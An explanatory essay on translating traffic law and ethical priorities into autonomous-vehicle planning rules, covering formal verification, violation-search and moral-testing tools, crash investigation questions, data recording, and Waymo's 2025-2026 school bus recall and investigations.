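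The teams also planned to use the rules differently. Kontrol mainly wanted to check vehicles while they were driving, when the software may have only a small part of the trajectory. It is easy to measure how long a vehicle signalled before a turn once the trip is over, but during the trip the planner may decide to turn when the vehicle is already too close to the junction to signal for long enough.

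Nevada's signalling rule gives exact distances but still has gaps. A vehicle that turns into a block 80 feet long and turns again at the end cannot signal for the required 100 feet before the second turn. Another Nevada rule forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. This conflicts with the requirement to signal for 300 feet outside towns only if entering the lane and turning left are separate manoeuvres with separate signals. A driver who kept the left signal on from well before the lane would arguably satisfy both rules.

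The yielding rule doesn't define yielding. It is unclear who has to yield when two cars approach at the same time, or at very different speeds. The teams also had to decide which area the other car must clear. If that area is the whole intersection, the vehicle has to wait until the other car has left. If it is only the patch where the two paths cross, the vehicle can go sooner. Two auditors could watch the same recording and disagree about whether the vehicle broke the rule.

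The researchers discussed these sources of disagreement instead of comparing the two sets of formulas in detail, and they warned that two may not represent the full range of interpretations. Two rules are also a small sample. Still, a rule whose distances are specified in the law produced different results, and the rules in an ethical tier are usually much vaguer.

Formal methods can help check a translation of traffic law into digital rules. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined two such methods to verify that digital rules are consistent with the original text, then used the rules to assess vehicles in simulation. But if legislators never decided whether "yield" refers to the whole intersection, no method can settle the question. A regulator would have to choose one reading and publish the formal version, so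 that manufacturers and auditors use the same rule.

### Searching the code for broken rules

Once a rule is in formal language, a tool can look for violations before the vehicle drives anywhere. *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* (2021) presents one called AVChecker, which works in three steps:

1. The user writes a driving rule as a formal specification.
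2. The tool analyses the driving software without running it and extracts the code that affects that rule.
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a situation in which the software breaks the rule.

Suppose the code stops the vehicle for a pedestrian on a crossing only if the pedestrian is within three metres of its path, while the rule requires it to stop for anyone on the crossing. The solver could return a case in which the pedestrian is on the crossing but 3.5 metres from the path. A test driver might travel a long way before meeting a pedestrian in that position.

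The researchers used AVChecker to check two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, against 28 real driving rules about crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections. They found 19 true violations, seven of which could create a severe risk of hitting a pedestrian or blocking traffic. Ordinary testing had not removed these basic faults from widely available driving software, though the developers may have fixed them since 2021.

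These violations concern individual rules, not the order between them. If the user enters only the ban on driving in the emergency lane, the solver will report the swerve around the Italian pedestrian as a violation. To test the order, the user has to write the override into the rule, so that the vehicle must enter the lane if no other trajectory misses the pedestrian and must otherwise stay out. The solver can then search for cases where the vehicle enters the lane unnecessarily or stays out when it must enter.

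A solver works only on code where developers have written the decision as conditions. If a neural network makes the decision, testers usually have to run the system. *VioHawk* (2024) describes searching for traffic violations in simulation. Tools of this kind keep changing a scene, for example by adding another vehicle, until the driving system breaks a law.

### Testing moral choices in simulation

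Simulation can also test choices between harms, but testers first need to know what the right choice is. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoid part of this problem with metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes one feature of a scene and checks whether the vehicle's behaviour changes as it should. The tester needs a principle for how the two results should be related, but doesn't need an agreed answer for either scene.

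Tang and colleagues drew four principles from sources that include the Moral Machine experiment and the German ethics commission's rules:

| Principle | What the driving system must do |
|---|---|
| Treat individuals equally | Behave identically when only a feature such as age, gender or skin tone changes |
| Put human life above animal life | Be less likely to hit a person than a pet |
| Minimise casualties | Cause no more casualties than there are people in the emptier of two lanes |
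| Consider traffic conditions | Be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than pedestrians who are obeying them |

Tang and colleagues tested the driving system built into a commercial simulator, VIRES VTD. They started the car at a high speed, such as 100 km/h, to make a collision unavoidable. In one scene, a woman was on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl was in the left lane. The car tended to hit the girl. In another scene, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. They give no number of runs and no failure rate, so the examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

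The examples don't establish the cause either. A car that always swerves left to avoid obstacles would hit the girl regardless of her age. Testers could check this by putting the girl in front of the car and the woman in the left lane. If the car then hits the woman, position probably explains the result. If it hits the girl again, her age or size probably matters. Even then, the fault might be in detection rather than in the ranking of harms. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which perception models' rate of missed detections was 20.14% higher for children than for adults.

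Tang and colleagues consider their principles widely accepted, but a vehicle could fail the tests while working as intended. Under D'Amato and colleagues' duty of care, if two people step in front of a vehicle and swerving would endanger one person who was safe, the vehicle brakes in its lane and hits the two. It then fails the casualty test. The last principle is also doubtful in Germany, where it is unclear whether a vehicle may treat jaywalkers differently.

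An auditor could keep the method but take the tests from the order that the authorities approved. The Italian car, for instance, needs at least these four scenes:

- **A pedestrian 12 metres ahead, with the emergency lane clear.** The car should swerve.
- **The same scene without the pedestrian.** The car should stay in its lane.
- **The same scene with the pedestrian 20 metres ahead.** The car should brake in its lane, because it can stop.
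- **The original scene with a stranded motorist in the emergency lane.** The right action depends on how the order ranks harms.

Comparing the first scene with each of the others tests a different part of the order. A car that swerves in all four scenes may correctly rank a life above a lane marking, but it lacks the conditions for when to act on that ranking.

### Eight questions after a crash

Suppose the car fails on a real road. The pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and the emergency lane is clear, but the car brakes in its own lane and hits the pedestrian. Glavaničová and Pascucci propose eight questions for the investigation. The middle column gives examples of faults an investigator might find in this crash.

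| Question | Possible fault | Who may have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the car follow its programmed rules? | The planner chose to swerve, but the steering did not respond | Depends on questions 6 to 8 |
| 2. Are the intended rules consistent? | One rule requires the swerve and another forbids it, with no priority between them | The experts who wrote the rules |
| 3. Does the programmed order match the intended one? | The program ranks the lane ban above the pedestrian | The software developers |
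| 4. Do the programmed ethical rules match the intended ones? | The rule about swerving covers only pedestrians on zebra crossings | The developers, in some cases |
| 5. Do the programmed traffic rules match the intended ones? | The program treats a broken line as one the car may never cross | The developers |
| 6. Did the manufacturer design the car properly? | The steering motor was too weak for a sudden swerve | The manufacturer |
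| 7. Was the road suitable? | Worn markings made the emergency lane impossible to recognise | The civil engineers |
| 8. Did something unforeseen interfere? | Lightning struck the car | Nobody who built the system, though a pedestrian or another driver might be responsible |

If the answer to question 1 is yes, the investigator goes through questions 2 to 5, and otherwise skips to question 6. If the car's design is sound, the investigator repeats the first six questions for every other autonomous vehicle involved before considering the road. If the investigator has still found nothing after question 8, Glavaničová and Pascucci conclude that the rules need revision.

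The procedure's weak point is that no question directly covers whether the intended order was any good. Suppose the experts had ranked the lane ban above the pedestrian's life. Their rules would be consistent, the program would match them and the car would have followed the program. Under the procedure, the investigator would then return to question 1 to look for a failure to follow instructions, although the car had followed all of them. Glavaničová and Pascucci accept that experts may be responsible when vehicles raise new moral problems, but an investigator should consider the experts' responsibility right after question 2, before inspecting the steering.

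A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, shows why this matters. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). An empty Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The taxi braked and stopped in its lane, and she reported minor injuries.

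*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement from Waymo, the company under investigation, that the taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also said that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

On those figures, a slightly lower approach speed would have made a large difference. The braking that slowed the taxi from 17 to 6 mph would, in the same distance, have stopped a vehicle travelling at:

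√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining how the taxi was supposed to drive near schools at drop-off times and whether it kept to the posted speed limits. If it exceeded a limit, the eight questions should help to find out why. But if it obeyed all its rules, the important question is whether they should have required it to drive more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

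### Who is to blame for a missing rule

Glavaničová and Pascucci argue that programmers should generally not face sanctions when the programmed ethical rules fail to cover a situation. Citing Goodall, they reason that nobody can write ethical rules for every circumstance. They are more willing to hold programmers liable if a programmed rule contradicts a specific rule the experts gave them. They see no excuse for software that fails to encode every traffic rule, because a highway code states its conventions clearly.

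Blame then depends on whether a missing rule is ethical or legal, which is often unclear. For instance, the duty to avoid the Italian pedestrian is an ethical principle and, as they read it, also part of the highway code. A programmer who left it out would have a good excuse if it were treated as an ethical principle, but none if it were treated as law.

It can also be unclear whether a rule is missing or wrong. Suppose the experts' rules require the swerve, but the program contains only the ban on the emergency lane. The program is incomplete because it has no instruction to swerve, and it is also incorrect because a car that follows the ban breaks the experts' rule. Glavaničová and Pascucci would generally excuse the programmer for an incomplete program but might not for an incorrect one.

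It seems better to judge developers by what they could have foreseen and how carefully they worked. Glavaničová and Pascucci's own discussion of responsibility supports this. They call a developer reckless who is unsure how to read the order and guesses when an expert could be asked, and negligent one who does too few checks. Either could leave out an ethical rule. Any developer should foresee a pedestrian crossing away from a zebra crossing, but might reasonably fail to think of a person hidden under a fallen mattress.

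Their claim is more convincing for individual programmers than for companies. It depends on separate experts writing the rules that programmers encode. A company that does both jobs cannot blame an outside committee for the gaps. The company also decides where its vehicles operate, so it can keep them away from situations its rules do not cover. Once a gap has caused one incident, the company can no longer say that nobody could have thought of it.

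### What the vehicle has to record

To answer the eight questions, investigators need records made at the time. A letter that NHTSA sent to Waymo in December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), is a useful model. For each incident in which a vehicle may have illegally passed a school bus, the regulator requested:

- the exact software version, including recent updates;
- whether the vehicle was working normally and within its operational design domain;
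- the time of any request for remote assistance, with video of the assistance;
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it;
- the vehicle's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements, synchronised with the video;
- a short explanation of the decisions that led to the possible violation.

NHTSA also asked for the date of every relevant software change since March 2020, the reason for it, and how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

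For a planner with ranked rules, the record should also include the trajectories that the planner rejected, with their violation scores. In the Italian crash, video would show only that the car braked. The list of rejected trajectories could separate three explanations:

- If the list contains no swerve, the planner never generated one.
- If it contains a swerve with a predicted collision in the empty emergency lane, the car detected or predicted something that was not there.
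- If it contains a swerve that the planner correctly predicted to be safe, the ranking is at fault.

The record can be small. A planner that scores 40 trajectories on 14 rules ten times a second produces 5,600 scores a second. At eight bytes each, a minute of scores takes up about 2.7 megabytes, roughly as much as one photograph. The car would also have to record which rules were active and which thresholds applied, because a rule the software had switched off would leave no score.

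### Planners without a readable order

A planner that ranks trajectories by their violation scores does so in a separate step, which an investigator can read and repeat. A planner learned from data may have no such step. It converts sensor data into a trajectory through millions of calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the output resembles good driving, but no single number has to represent the priority of avoiding a pedestrian over obeying a lane marking.

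A trained planner may not rank the rules consistently. Training rewards good trajectories in the examples provided, so a planner could prioritise pedestrians over lane markings in daylight but do the reverse at night if the examples contained few pedestrians after dark. An auditor can test thousands of scenes and describe the pattern, but the next scene may not fit it. Similarly, the company's explanation after a crash may be plausible without identifying what caused the manoeuvre.

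Handwritten code can also be unclear. *Code is Ethics*, by Drechsler and Lüth, argues that programs never make ethical decisions by themselves; developers make them and encode them, often without noticing. Drechsler and Lüth recommend formal specifications, which state what a program must do more briefly and clearly than the code does. In their example, a bank's program calculates how much credit to offer, and one line of the specification requires the result to stay the same whatever the customer's postal code. This rules out one form of discrimination without revealing the bank's formula.

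A regulator could require that a vehicle choose the same trajectory regardless of a pedestrian's gender. Testers could look for violations even if the manufacturer kept its planner secret. For a learned planner, passing the tests would support but not prove compliance.

Writing a specification can also show that a vehicle lacks the information to follow a rule. Drechsler and Lüth model a car whose sensors represent obstacles only as a set of points. That car cannot count people, so it cannot follow a rule about saving the larger group unless a designer adds a way to identify people from the points. Anyone reading the specification could see the decision to add it.

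Wongpiromsarn suggests using ranked rules to evaluate a learned planner's trajectories. If this is done and the manufacturer records which trajectories are rejected, an auditor can at least read the order of the rules, but not why the planner proposed some trajectories and left out others.

### Waymo and the school buses

American regulators have investigated a fault in a deployed vehicle's priorities. Most states require drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on October 17, 2025. A Waymo vehicle had come out of a side street and driven around a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off.

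*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed in December, explains one cause. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its vehicles from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Some vehicles stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software classified them as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

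In Glavaničová and Pascucci's terms, the order was incorrect and incomplete. The law requires drivers to stay stopped, but in these situations the software ranked keeping out of the way above that. The remedy reversed the ranking.

The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software classified vehicles as blocking a bus when it previously had not. A clean driving record is therefore weak evidence that an order is right, because the situation that exposes a wrong priority may not have arisen yet. A developer also needs to test the order again after changing the predictions, even if the rules are unchanged.

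An investigator working through the eight questions would find the wrong priority at question 3. Stopping there would miss the change in the predictions, which helps to explain why the problem began when it did. Investigators should therefore work through the remaining questions even after they find a fault.

Waymo updated all the affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, but vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin school district counted five incidents in November after software updates. Some of those vehicles may not have had the complete update yet. Blad reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, and that a spokesman said they had continued after the December recall.

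At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary details of the January 12 case in Austin, in which a remote operator gave wrong information. The vehicle was the first to stop for the bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

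On these facts, the priority order may have been right but applied to wrong information. None of the eight questions covers a remote agent's answer, so an investigator would need to add a question about it. The developer could also change how the vehicle uses such answers, for example by keeping it stopped if its own cameras still show an extended stop arm.

NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. These later incidents show that a company cannot assume that correcting one contributing fault has solved the problem. The corrected priority may still have worked, since the vehicles could have passed the buses because of poor detection, wrong remote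 answers or some other priority. NHTSA intends to determine the causes.

Waymo said in January that it was confident its vehicles were safer around school buses than human drivers. The Austin school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 before it installed cameras on its buses, according to School Transportation News. Waymo's 23 incidents cannot be compared directly with that total because Waymo has far fewer vehicles than there are human drivers in Austin. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encountered. NHTSA's request for Waymo's number was therefore important, but regulators would also need an estimate for human drivers.

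The company also has to decide what its vehicles should do while engineers look for the cause. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating when students were using the buses, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to take vehicles off the road once there is proof that they are breaking traffic rules. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its vehicles. A regulator could set such criteria before approving a fleet, for example by requiring vehicles to stay away from school buses if they exceed a set number of violations per thousand encounters.

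Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a vehicle can pass a bus illegally without being cited, so NHTSA will need the vehicles' records and the buses' camera footage to tell whether the violations have stopped.
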